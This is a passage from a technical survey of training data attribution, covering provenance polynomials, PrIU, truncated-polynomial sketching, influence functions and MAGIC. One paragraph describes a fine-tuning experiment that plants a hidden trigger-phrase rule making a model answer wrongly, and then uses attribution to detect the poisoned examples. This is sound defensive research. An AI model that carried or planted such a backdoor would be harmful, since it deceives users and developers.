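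In the Oslo query, the lineage excluded the Green team's tuple because the join discarded it. Gradient descent almost never discards an example completely, so the answer "Oslo" has the same lineage as a line of poetry from the same model, and that lineage doesn't help a reader explain either output.

### Two examples and three updates

A polynomial contains more information. For example, suppose a model consists of a single number w and has two training examples, a with the target 4 and b with the target 8. The loss is half the squared distance from the target, so the gradients are w − 4 and w − 8. Training starts at w = 0, uses a step size of 0.5, and processes a, b, and then a again.

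Let the symbols a and b also stand for the presence of the examples, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Multiplying each gradient by its symbol gives the updates w − 0.5a(w − 4), w − 0.5b(w − 8), and the first one again:

| After | w as a polynomial | w with both examples |
|---|---|---|
| the start | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2a | 2 |
| b | 2a + 4b − ab | 5 |
| a again | 4a + 4b − 3ab − a² + ½a²b | 4.5 |

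The last row comes from multiplying out (2a + 4b − ab) − 0.5a(2a + 4b − ab − 4). It contains the results of four different training runs:

| Examples in the training data | Calculation | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 + 4 − 3 − 1 + ½ | 4.5 |
| only b | 4 | 4 |
| only a | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing a lowers w by 0.5, and removing b lowers it by 1.5. Removing both lowers it by 4.5, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, because when only one example is removed, the other partly compensates. The Shapley values, 1.75 for a and 2.75 for b, add up to 4.5, the effect of removing both.

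The result also depends on the order of the training examples. If training processes a twice and then b, the term −3ab becomes −2ab and w ends at 5.5. By contrast, the answer to a database query never depends on the order in which a table stores its tuples.

### Why the terms are not witnesses

Each term of the Oslo polynomial identifies tuples that are enough to produce Oslo, and no other term can cancel it. In the gradient descent polynomial, terms can offset one another. Training on a alone gives 3, not 4, because −a² corrects the term 4a for the second pass over the same example. The term −3ab reduces the total when both examples are present, so it does not represent a way of producing the result.

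Witnesses still exist, but finding them requires evaluating the whole polynomial. Suppose a program prints "four" if w is within 0.25 of 4. Example b alone gives that output, so {b} is a witness. Adding example a moves w to 4.5, and the program no longer prints "four", so {a, b} is not a witness even though it contains {b}.

### Annotated matrices

Real models compute with vectors and matrices. Annotations can follow these calculations too, because matrix addition and multiplication obey fixed laws.

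Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, extended provenance to these operations. They built on the method for totals, which pairs an annotation with a number, and paired annotations with matrices instead. As *On matrices and K-relations* (2019) notes, a symbol in this approach stands for a whole matrix, not for one of its entries. If p ∗ A is the matrix A with the annotation p, the rule for products is

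(p ∗ A)(q ∗ B) = (p · q) ∗ (AB)

A table of training data is a matrix with one row per example, and one can write it as a sum of annotated rows. Negative numbers stay inside the matrices, so the annotations remain ordinary provenance polynomials. In this notation, the final value in the example is

a ∗ 4 + b ∗ 4 + ab ∗ (−3) + a² ∗ (−1) + a²b ∗ ½

This satisfies the semiring rules, but the negative contributions are still there, and ab ∗ (−3) is no more a derivation than −3ab was.

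### PrIU

*PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) applies annotated matrices to training. It updates a regression model after someone deletes training examples, for instance because they were faulty, without retraining the model from scratch.

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x by computing xᵀw, where w is now the vector of parameters. For a batch of B examples, the update is

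w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − (2η/B) · Σ xᵢ(xᵢᵀw − yᵢ)

Here η sets the step size and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. With a single feature equal to 1, batches of one example, η = 0.25 and λ = 0, this is the same update as in the example with a and b.

PrIU gives the features and the label of example i the same symbol pᵢ. Multiplying out the update gives

W_new = [(1 − ηλ)I − (2η/P) · Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢxᵢᵀ] W + (2η/P) · Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢyᵢ

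where W is the annotated version of w, and I is the identity matrix. The squares appear because xᵢxᵢᵀ uses the features twice and xᵢyᵢ uses the features and the label. P stands for the number of examples left in the batch. Semirings have no division, so the fraction is only notation until every symbol is 0 or 1 and P becomes a whole number.

PrIU gets the effect of setting a deleted example's symbol to 0 without ever writing out the polynomial:

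1. During the original training, it saves the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Σ xᵢyᵢ for each batch.
2. After a deletion, it subtracts the deleted examples' share from the saved sums.
3. It repeats all the updates with the corrected sums.

PrIU saves computation in the second step by processing only the deleted examples. If 10 examples are deleted from a batch of 10,000, PrIU computes the contributions of 10 examples instead of 9,990. For linear regression, this gives exactly the same model as retraining on the same batches. PrIU also compresses the saved sums to reduce time and memory use, but this introduces a small error. PrIU-opt, a faster version for data with few features, approximates further.

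Logistic regression, which sorts examples into classes, is harder because its update contains the function f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for which semirings have no rule. PrIU divides the range from −20 to 20 into a million intervals and approximates the function in each with a straight line. It records which line it used for each example at each update of the original training and reuses those lines after a deletion.

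This makes the update linear in w, but the tracking is no longer exact. The choice of line depends on w, and therefore on all earlier examples, but it carries no annotation. Wu and colleagues prove that the error stays small if the intervals are short and the deleted examples are a small fraction of the data.

### Repeated use and convergence

Training normally runs until the parameters converge, meaning they stop changing much. Wu and colleagues prove that the annotated expression may fail to converge even when the parameters do.

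A model trained only on example a shows why. After t updates,

w = 4 − 4(1 − a/2)ᵗ

With a = 1, this approaches 4. After ten updates it is 3.996. But the polynomial after ten updates begins

20a − 45a² + 60a³ − 52.5a⁴ + …

and the coefficient of a is 2t, which grows forever. Large positive and negative terms almost cancel to give a number near 4. A penalty λ makes the coefficient of each fixed power settle eventually, but the coefficients can still grow without limit from one power to the next. The proof in the paper follows a term whose power rises with the number of updates.

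Wu and colleagues restore convergence by assuming that a · a = a, so that the annotation records whether training used an example but not how often. More exactly, their theorem concerns the expected value of the expression, since the batches are random. The polynomial with a and b then shrinks to

3a + 4b − 2.5ab

Each coefficient is now a combination of ordinary training results. Training on a gives 3, training on b gives 4, and training on both gives 4.5, so the coefficient −2.5 is 4.5 − 3 − 4. If training converges on every subset of the examples, the coefficients therefore converge too. Wu and colleagues' published proof for logistic regression only puts a fixed bound on the distance from the limit and does not show that the distance shrinks to zero.

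The assumption does not affect deletion, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but it gives wrong results for an example that counts only partly. With a = ½ and b = 1, the full polynomial gives 4.375 and the short one gives 4.25.

### Speed and accuracy of PrIU

With less than 1% of the examples deleted, PrIU-opt was up to 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times faster for logistic regression. The speedup was smaller for larger models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images for which the model needs about 30,000 parameters, PrIU was 2.6 times faster, and on a sparse text dataset it saved only about 10% of the time. These times exclude the recording done during the original training. On CIFAR-10, PrIU used 34 times as much memory as retraining.

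Wu and colleagues also compared PrIU-opt with influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion from the finished model without repeating any updates. They extended an influence method for single examples to whole groups. In the hardest test, they corrupted 20% of the examples, trained a model on everything, and then removed the corrupted examples. Similarity in the table measures how closely the direction of the parameter vector matches that of the retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match:

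| Dataset | Accuracy of retraining and of PrIU-opt | Accuracy of influence functions | Similarity, PrIU-opt | Similarity, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cov (small batches) | 48.76% | 36.93% | 0.992 | 0.624 |
| HIGGS | 52.99% | 47.99% | 0.979 | −0.040 |
| Heartbeat | 82.78% | 74.34% | 1.00 | 0.143 |

A model that always chose the most common class in each dataset would score about the same, so the identical accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem that PrIU-opt came close to retraining. The similarity of the parameters is better evidence. Influence functions were up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt, but the original influence-function method was designed for removing a single example, far fewer than the 20% deleted here.

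Wu and colleagues hope that their work will lead to methods for deep neural networks. One obstacle is that a network multiplies parameters together. Suppose a model predicts the product of two parameters, both starting at 1, and trains repeatedly on one example. Each update raises the highest power of the example's symbol from m to 3m + 1. After ten updates, the highest power is 29,524, compared with 10 for the model with a single number.

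### Training with truncated polynomials

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) avoids such powers by discarding all terms above a fixed degree. It aims to predict how a model would behave if it had been trained without a given set of examples. Gunn describes training as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Each example i has a removal weight uᵢ, and the circuit multiplies the example's gradient by 1 − uᵢ. A weight of 0 keeps the example and a weight of 1 removes it.

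If u and v are the removal weights of a and b, substituting a = 1 − u and b = 1 − v into the polynomial gives

4.5 − 1.5v − 2uv − ½u² − ½u²v

The constant, 4.5, is the result of the actual training, and the other terms describe departures from it. Low-degree terms should therefore be enough for small deletions. If the degree-3 term is dropped, the polynomial still gives exactly 4 when a is deleted and exactly 3 when b is deleted, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0 when both are deleted.

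To get these terms, one can run the training program on polynomials in a variable z instead of on numbers. If both removal weights equal z, the three updates give

0 → 2 − 2z → 5 − 4z − z² → 4.5 − 1.5z − 2.5z² − ½z³

A run truncated at degree s drops every power above zˢ as soon as it appears. Each number in the computation becomes a list of s + 1 coefficients, so the run takes about s log s times as long as ordinary training. Exponentials and divisions also work on truncated polynomials, because one can replace the function with its Taylor expansion. For example, when s = 2, e to the power 1 + z becomes e + ez + ½ez².

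### Random directions

The run above shows only what happens if both examples fade out together. A training set of n examples has nʳ coefficients of degree r, so with a trillion examples, storing even the degree-2 coefficients would be impossible.

Gunn therefore runs the training k times, each time in a random direction. In each run, example j gets the removal weight ψⱼz, where ψ is a random vector of n complex numbers with length 1. Each run produces a model whose parameters are truncated polynomials. The method stores these k models before anyone asks a question about them.

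A question consists of a measurement, such as the probability that the model writes a certain sentence, and a set D of examples to remove. The method applies the measurement to each stored model, which gives a polynomial with coefficients q₀, q₁, …, q_s. Each run then gives an estimate of the degree-r part of the answer:

C(n + r − 1, r) · q_r · (sum of the conjugates of ψⱼ over all j in D)ʳ

The first factor is a binomial coefficient that corrects the scale. The estimate from a single run is very noisy, but over many random directions the contributions of examples outside D average out to zero. Real numbers would not work because their squares are never negative and so cannot cancel. The method averages the estimates within several groups of runs, takes the median of the averages to limit the effect of a few extreme runs, and adds up the results for all degrees.

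Gunn's example is an artist who suspects that a model's output derives from their work. One would search the training data for the artist's works, take these as D, and predict how likely the same output would have been without them. The stored models can be used even if the measurement is chosen after training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on the stability assumption that Liaw and colleagues later used for tokens in a prompt. For training, this means that interactions shrink quickly as they involve more examples. Specifically, the coefficients of degree r have a combined size of at most α(B)/Bʳ for every B > 0. The condition applies to training and measurement combined, so individual parameters may be unstable as long as the measured output is stable.

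For a set of d deleted examples, the error is then at most

ε · α(4√d)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Compared with ordinary training, storage and use of the model, each cost rises by a factor of about log(1/δ)/ε², apart from smaller factors that depend on ε. Prediction also has to read the d random numbers that belong to the deleted examples.

Earlier methods with provable guarantees for deep learning replace the real model with a simpler one, usually by assuming that the effects of separate examples add up. This causes an error that more computation cannot remove. In the example with a and b, the separate effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is 4.5. Under Gunn's assumption, more computation can make the error arbitrarily small.

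For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the values chosen in the proof require polynomials of degree 3 and about 83,000 training runs. Halving ε multiplies the number of runs by about four. Such proofs usually overestimate the number needed, so far fewer runs may be enough in practice.

### Experiments with a very small model

Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a minimal language model by Andrej Karpathy that learns to produce names. The model trained for 1,000 steps, with one name per step. Gunn changed a constant in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, and replaced a function that has a sharp corner with a smooth function.

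In the first experiment, Gunn estimated the size of the coefficients for degrees r up to 100. They shrank roughly as 2^(−c · r^(3/2)) for some constant c, which is fast enough for the theorem.

The second experiment removed the 18 names that contain the letter x and measured the loss on the name "max". Exact expansions of higher degree followed the true loss better than a straight line did. The full method, with 500 random directions, also did better with degrees 2 and 3 than with degree 1, although the random error grows with the degree for a deletion of this size. Its degree 3 estimate was closer to the true loss than the exact degree 3 expansion was, a result Gunn attributes to chance.

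### A comparison with evaluation in another semiring

Gunn does not mention provenance semirings, but the method closely resembles evaluating a query in another semiring. Truncated polynomials form a commutative semiring, and running the training program on them gives the same result as computing the full polynomial and then substituting ψⱼz for each removal weight. The factorization theorem of Green and colleagues establishes the same kind of equivalence for positive queries.

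The resemblance is limited because the training polynomial can be evaluated in fewer systems. A positive query works in every commutative semiring, so the Oslo polynomial also gives the witnesses and the time of the quickest check. Training needs numbers such as −0.5, so its polynomial makes sense only in systems that contain the real numbers and allow subtraction. It cannot be evaluated with true and false, or with sets of witnesses.

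Habashy, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Dual-Number Associative Arrays for One-Pass Provenance and Sensitivity*, do connect such expansions with semiring provenance, though not for training and only up to degree 1. They define pairs over any commutative semiring, with the rules

- (a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d)
- (a, b) · (c, d) = (a · c, a · d + b · c)

Over the complex numbers, these are Gunn's polynomials with s = 1. Habashy and colleagues mainly study the semiring in which addition means taking the smaller value and multiplication means ordinary addition, and they use it to find shortest paths. In this semiring, the second entry is the length of the shortest path through a chosen link, excluding the length of the link itself.

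The same calculation works for the quickest check of Oslo, which takes 5 minutes. For Cai's tuple r3, the second entry is 6, the time for s2. Adding the 1 minute for r3 gives 7, so r3 is not part of the quickest check. For Ben's tuple r2, the second entry is 3. Adding the 2 minutes for r2 gives 5, so r2 is part of the quickest check. So an expansion of degree 1 can identify inputs that belong to a particular derivation even in a semiring without subtraction, whereas in training it gives only a rate of change.

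### Large models

No one has shown that large language models are stable in Gunn's sense. Gunn did not measure how α changes with the number of examples or parameters, and calls the experiments a proof of concept. Results from a model trained for a thousand steps are weak evidence about one trained on trillions of tokens, particularly if small early differences grow over a long training run.

Even if the coefficients shrink as fast as they seemed to in microgpt, the guarantee weakens quickly for larger deletions. Suppose their size at degree r is 2^(−r^(3/2)). Then α(4√d) is about 2 for one deleted example but about 1,100 for 18. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed error for 18 examples would be over 100, too large to be useful when the loss is only a few units. The microgpt experiment did far better than this bound with only 500 directions, so the method may work well even where the theorem guarantees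 little, but only tests on larger models can show whether it does.

The method also requires running the training program with all the data in the original order, so it cannot start from a finished model, and outsiders cannot apply it to a model whose training data are secret. For a leading model, even a few hundred extra training runs would be too expensive.

The result would be a deletion effect, which should be close to zero for any one of a thousand pages that state the same fact. Gunn's method can remove all thousand pages at once, unlike a method that scores single examples, but someone has to find the pages first.

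## Influence functions and what they leave out

Gunn's method needs many extra training runs because it tracks how training examples act together. Influence functions leave out these interactions and estimate only how an output responds to a tiny change in the weight of one training example. This reduces the compute enough to make them practical for large language models, and most methods of training data attribution are influence functions or closely related to them.

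### The formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how strongly a single observation affects an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017, and by 2023 researchers had applied an approximate version to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on N examples, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on training example z. Let m(θ) be a measure of the output in question, usually the loss on the answer. The estimated change in m after removing z is

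(1/N) · ∇m(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Read from right to left, the terms have these roles:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on z. Training on z pushes the parameters against this gradient, so without z they would drift along it.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the push into a shift of the parameters, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.
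- ∇m(θ) is the gradient of the measure. It turns the shift into a change in the output.
- 1/N is the weight of one example in the average loss.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from two linear approximations. The first estimates how the parameters change as the weight of z falls from 1/N to 0, and the second estimates how m changes as a result.

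If a model has a single number w and two training examples, a with the target 4 and b with the target 8, training it to the lowest possible average loss gives w = 6. The gradient for a is then 6 − 4 = 2, H is 1, and the measure is w itself. The formula predicts that removing a raises w by ½ · 2 = 1, to 7, but the true value without a is 8. The estimate is only half the true change because one of two examples is a large part of the data. With 1,000 such examples, the estimate would be 0.1% too small.

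The prediction also depends on training having reached the minimum. In the earlier example, w was 4.5 after the three updates a, b, a, and removing a lowered it to 4. When training reaches the minimum, removing a raises w instead.

Developers rarely train language models to a minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The Hessian then has no inverse, or the formula no longer describes a minimum. The usual remedies, such as adding a constant to the curvature, make the calculation possible but move the result away from the actual effect of removing training data.

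The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate it in different ways, while gradient similarity leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly. Sindlinger and colleagues found gradient similarity the weakest of the three methods they tested. They also divided every gradient by its length, as TrackStar does, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate. The resulting scores can rank examples but no longer estimate the size of any change. They also favored very short texts, and fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked high for questions about facts.

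### Following the training run

Trajectory methods use the steps of training, not only the finished model. TracIn compares gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results. Unrolled differentiation is more exact because it follows a small change in an example's weight through every later update.

For the updates a, b, a, the first use of a raises w from 0 to 2. Each of the two later updates moves w halfway to its target, which halves the earlier contribution, so 0.5 of the original 2 remains. The second use of a lowers w from 5 to 4.5, a contribution of −0.5. The two contributions cancel, so a slight change in the weight of a has no effect on the result.

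*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this quantity exactly for real networks. It starts from the gradient of the measure at the end of training and works backward through the updates, recording how much each example's weight contributed at each step. A single backward pass scores every training example, but only for one output. In practice, this pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

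The method requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in the weights given to the training data changes the slope only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the classical formula approximates unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum, so it helps explain why the formula can work for neural networks.

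### A slope in place of a removal

The polynomial for the three updates was

w = 4a + 4b − 3ab − a² + ½a²b

With b = 1, w = 4 + a − ½a², and its slope with respect to a is 1 − a. The slope is 0 at a = 1, so MAGIC would score example a as zero even with perfect arithmetic. But deleting the example, which sets a to 0, lowers w by 0.5.

The gap comes from the square, which appears because a is used more than once. Replacing a² with a, as Wu and colleagues did to make their annotations converge, gives 3a + 4b − 2.5ab. Its slope in a is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which equals the deletion effect. The two match because a polynomial without powers is a straight line in each symbol, so its slope in that symbol is constant.

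A better estimator can close this gap. Between a = 0 and a = 1, the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, and its average, 0.5, is the deletion effect. In general, adding up the slopes along the path from full weight to no weight gives the exact result, but each point on the path requires its own training run. Higher-degree terms, as in Gunn's scheme, can also capture the curvature. A developer who wants to know what happens if a source counts slightly less in the next training mix needs only the slope.

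### Sums in place of joint effects

A group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores, so the most influential group of a given size is easy to find. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that one takes the examples with the highest scores, but that this overcounts near-duplicates.

In the example, the separate effects of deleting a and b add up to 2, but deleting both changes w by 4.5. The separate effects are exact, so more accurate scores for single examples would not help. Adding only a to an empty training set contributes 3 and adding only b contributes 4, but adding both contributes 4.5, not 7. When examples overlap in this way, summing their separate effects overstates the effect of adding them together and understates the effect of removing them together.

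*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in small language models that learned arithmetic. Worked examples in the training data were unusually common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of the text blocks that MAGIC scored, and their scores averaged close to zero. But when the researchers deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks. The scores covered 100 training steps and the deletion lasted much longer, so the two results do not measure quite the same thing, but adding up the scores could not have predicted the outcome.

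Heo and colleagues add a term for pairs of examples. If u is the sum of the shifts H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ) over the group, the correction is

(1/2N²) · uᵀ · H_m · u

where H_m contains the second derivatives of the measure. The term is largest when the examples push the parameters in similar directions that matter for the output. On six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected scores followed the results of retraining much better than plain sums did.

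However, the correction covers only the measure and still adds up the parameter shifts. In the example with w, the measure is linear, so H_m is zero, the correction vanishes, and the whole interaction arises during training.

A datamodel is a function that predicts a model's output from which examples are in its training data. Researchers can fit one to the results of many training runs on different subsets. ContextCite does the same for sentences in a prompt. A linear datamodel adds up effects as influence functions do, but a datamodel need not be linear. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits one that includes interactions between 24 groups of training data. With 1,024 observations, it predicted the effects of removing several groups together with a smaller error than nine alternatives. Estimating interactions takes many observations, however. In a smaller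 test with 48 or 64 observations, an ordinary polynomial of degree 3 was better at finding which three groups interacted.

### No account of what is enough

Influence functions describe what happens near the full training set, but a witness, which is a set that produces the answer without the rest of the data, can be far from the full set. Training on b alone gives w = 4, but the slopes at w = 4.5 predict that removing a changes nothing, so they predict 4.5 for b alone. If a program prints "four" when w is within 0.25 of 4, {b} is a witness, but the predicted value of 4.5 is outside that range. For an empty training set, the slopes predict 3 instead of 0.

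More precise slopes would not show which training documents are sufficient to produce an answer. The definition of sufficiency also needs some adjustment for language models. A model trained on a single page about Oslo could not write a sentence, so any sufficient training set must include enough text to learn the language. One can keep a general collection of text fixed and ask which additional documents are enough to produce the answer, much as database tuples are divided into exogenous and endogenous ones. Testing this requires training a model on the fixed collection with each candidate set, because scores computed from the finished model cannot replace those runs.

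### Behavior, intervention and training process

Methods of estimating influence often produce different rankings for the same model and data. Researchers usually blame inaccurate approximations, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods often answer different questions. In their framework, a question about influence has three parts:

- The behavior B is the quantity to explain, such as the loss on an answer.
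- The intervention P is the change to a training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- The training process T determines how the model responds, for example by retraining from scratch or by taking one further step.

The influence on a query q is the expected value of B(q, θ′) − B(q, θ), where θ is the actual model and θ′ is the model that results from the intervention. Two methods that use different choices of B, P or T have a specification mismatch, and their results can differ even when both are computed exactly. If the choices are the same, any difference in the results means that at least one method has an approximation error.

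| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | loss on the query | more weight | one update |
| Trajectory methods | loss on the query | more weight | effects added up over the run |
| Influence functions | loss on the query | infinitesimally more weight | re-optimization near the final parameters |
| Leave-one-out | any behavior | removal | retraining |

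The same score can be exact or wrong, depending on what the user wanted to know. MAGIC's score of zero for example a is exactly right as a slope, but it is off by 0.5 as an estimate of the effect of removing that example.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Li and colleagues used a logistic regression model for small images of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute exact or nearly exact answers to each question. They then changed one part of the question at a time and measured how well the rankings of training examples agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the test with a small neural network:

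| Part changed | Comparison | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behavior | loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behavior | loss and logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | removal and a small increase in weight | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Intervention | removal and a larger increase in weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | one step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
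| Training process | one step and re-optimization | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The logit is the network's raw score for the correct class. The hard margin subtracts the strongest competitor's score, and the soft margin accounts for all competitors. The soft margin rises exactly when the loss falls, so the soft margin and the loss must rank the examples identically. The training process made the greatest difference. Gradient similarity measures the effect of one further training step, while influence functions measure the effect of re-optimization, so their rankings can be almost unrelated even when both methods are exact.

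The neural network's intervention results call for more caution. Removing an example and giving it more weight should have opposite effects, but the reported signs imply that both moved the loss in the same direction for about nine in ten examples. This is probably because the network had not reached a minimum, so the additional optimization changed it more than removing or reweighting a single example did.

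When Li and colleagues kept the question fixed, linear estimates of the loss and the hard margin became less accurate as the update grew. Estimates of the logit stayed accurate because a linear model's logit changes linearly with its parameters.

### A surrogate for the answer

Choosing which behavior to measure is a particular problem for language models. An influence function needs a measure with a gradient, and a written answer has none, because it stays the same as the parameters change slightly, then suddenly switches. Researchers therefore use a surrogate, usually the loss. Even an exact estimate of the loss describes only the loss, which can change while the meaning of the answer stays the same, as Worledge and colleagues showed with the diameter of the moon.

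Li and colleagues tested how much the surrogate matters by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. They replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in 500 training examples and the explanation with an unrelated one in another 500. They then scored how well attribution methods found each kind of altered example, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one.

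Surrogates based on the answer token found the wrong answers with scores of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the unrelated explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation and 0.24 with the margin of the answer. The loss on the whole response, the usual choice, was worse at finding wrong answers than at finding unrelated explanations, probably because the answer token has little weight in an average over a long text.

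In a second experiment, 500 training examples taught the model a hidden rule to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The fine-tuned model did so in 81% of such cases. TracIn found the responsible examples with a score of 0.87 when it used the logit of the answer, 0.48 with the loss on the whole response and 0.10 with the loss on the explanation. Fine-tuning again without the top 10% of examples in its best ranking lowered the rate of wrong answers in these cases to 5%, about the same as leaving out all 500 responsible examples.

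These experiments identify planted examples but do not measure each example's exact effect on the language model, which would require thousands of fine-tuning runs. The comparison between surrogates for TracIn is informative because only the surrogate changes. But three other methods, including TRAK, scored at most 0.22 with any surrogate, and without exact effects nobody can tell how much of the poor performance is due to a mismatch and how much to approximation error.

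The best surrogate also depended on the method. When Li and colleagues searched for wrong labels in a set of images, replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered an influence function's from 0.54 to 0.42. If the logit helped TracIn only by matching the behavior better than the loss did, it should have helped the influence function too, so approximation errors or differences in the training process must also play a part. To choose a surrogate that suits both the task and the method, as the paper advises, users need some examples whose effects are already known.

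### One run or an average over runs

Training involves chance, above all in the initial parameters and the order of the data. The two examples can appear in three different orders if training uses a twice and b once:

| Order | w with both examples | w without a | Effect of removing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, a | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a, b, a | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| a, a, b | 5.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

The average effect is about −0.67, which differs from the effect in each of the three runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports the same kind of variation for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. One example's score was high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared late.

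Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish two tasks. Their single-model task is to predict how a particular model would have turned out with different data if everything random stayed fixed. The older task is to predict how a newly trained model would turn out on average. An author who objects to an existing model's output needs an answer about that model, while a developer choosing data for the next one needs the average. Perfect answers for single runs would also give the average, but the average does not determine the answer for any one run.

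An average can also hide important effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of outputs with and without a training example. In a simple curve-fitting task, they found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

Measuring average effects directly requires many training runs. To test 50 training examples on a small GPT-2 model, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the examples, then repeated this for 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs.

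When a model helps produce its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, even fixing the seed does not determine what else should be held constant. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example can then change the examples that follow. One can replay the recorded data or let the model generate new data, and the two methods measure different effects.

### Tests against retraining

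The most common test of an influence method removes many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model without each one, and compares the measured outputs with those the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the correct order.

| Test | Training | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
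| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, stretches of 100 steps | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, full run from scratch | MAGIC, stabilized | 0.17 and 0.22 |

In the Gemma test, which removed 1% of the data, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) confirmed MAGIC's accuracy for fine-tuning by retraining a small language model 300 times for each amount of data removed. The correlation was above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5%. For an image network it fell from 0.91 to 0.78, as one would expect of a linear approximation applied to a larger change.

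Lee and colleagues' results show that how well MAGIC works depends heavily on the length of the run. In a run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but the correlations of 0.17 and 0.22, each based on 12 subsets, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In shorter tests, accuracy collapsed when a stretch lasted 400 steps. Those stretches also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

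Some errors are simpler to fix. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that many trajectory methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers train most modern models with AdamW, which also takes past gradients into account. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the effect of leaving one example out of a single update. With the AdamW version, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, depending on the step size. The remaining error grew with the step size and the number of updates still to come.

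Reducing the computation without losing accuracy is harder. One backward pass can measure a mixture of several outputs, so Chen and colleagues reconstruct the separate scores from a few well-chosen mixtures. With 50 backward passes, each paired with a forward pass, for 500 outputs, their best method reached a correlation of 0.39 on the small language model, compared with more than 0.99 for 500 separate passes.

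High correlations on random subsets also leave an important case untested. As Gunn points out, users may want to remove many closely related examples. Suppose a thousand pages state where the Red team's office is. Removing a random 1% of the data would remove about ten of them, and the model would still learn the fact from the other 990, so the test would never show what happens when all thousand are removed.

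### Whether a useful ranking needs exact effects

Defenders of influence functions can reply that a ranking may be useful even if its scores do not match the effect of removing any example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites a 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and colleagues, which found that practical influence functions can track how the model responds when it stays close to its current state, rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This quantity remains meaningful even where influence functions fail to predict the results of retraining.

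Yu and colleagues prefer to judge methods by whether they find the documents that state a fact. They argue that retraining is noisy, so agreement with it does not guarantee a better search. Their correction for well-learned tokens supports this view. It uses the gradient of a function that the model never trained on, so the score describes training less faithfully, but accuracy fell further when the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. Combined with counting only the highest-scoring tokens, the correction increased the loss of accuracy from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

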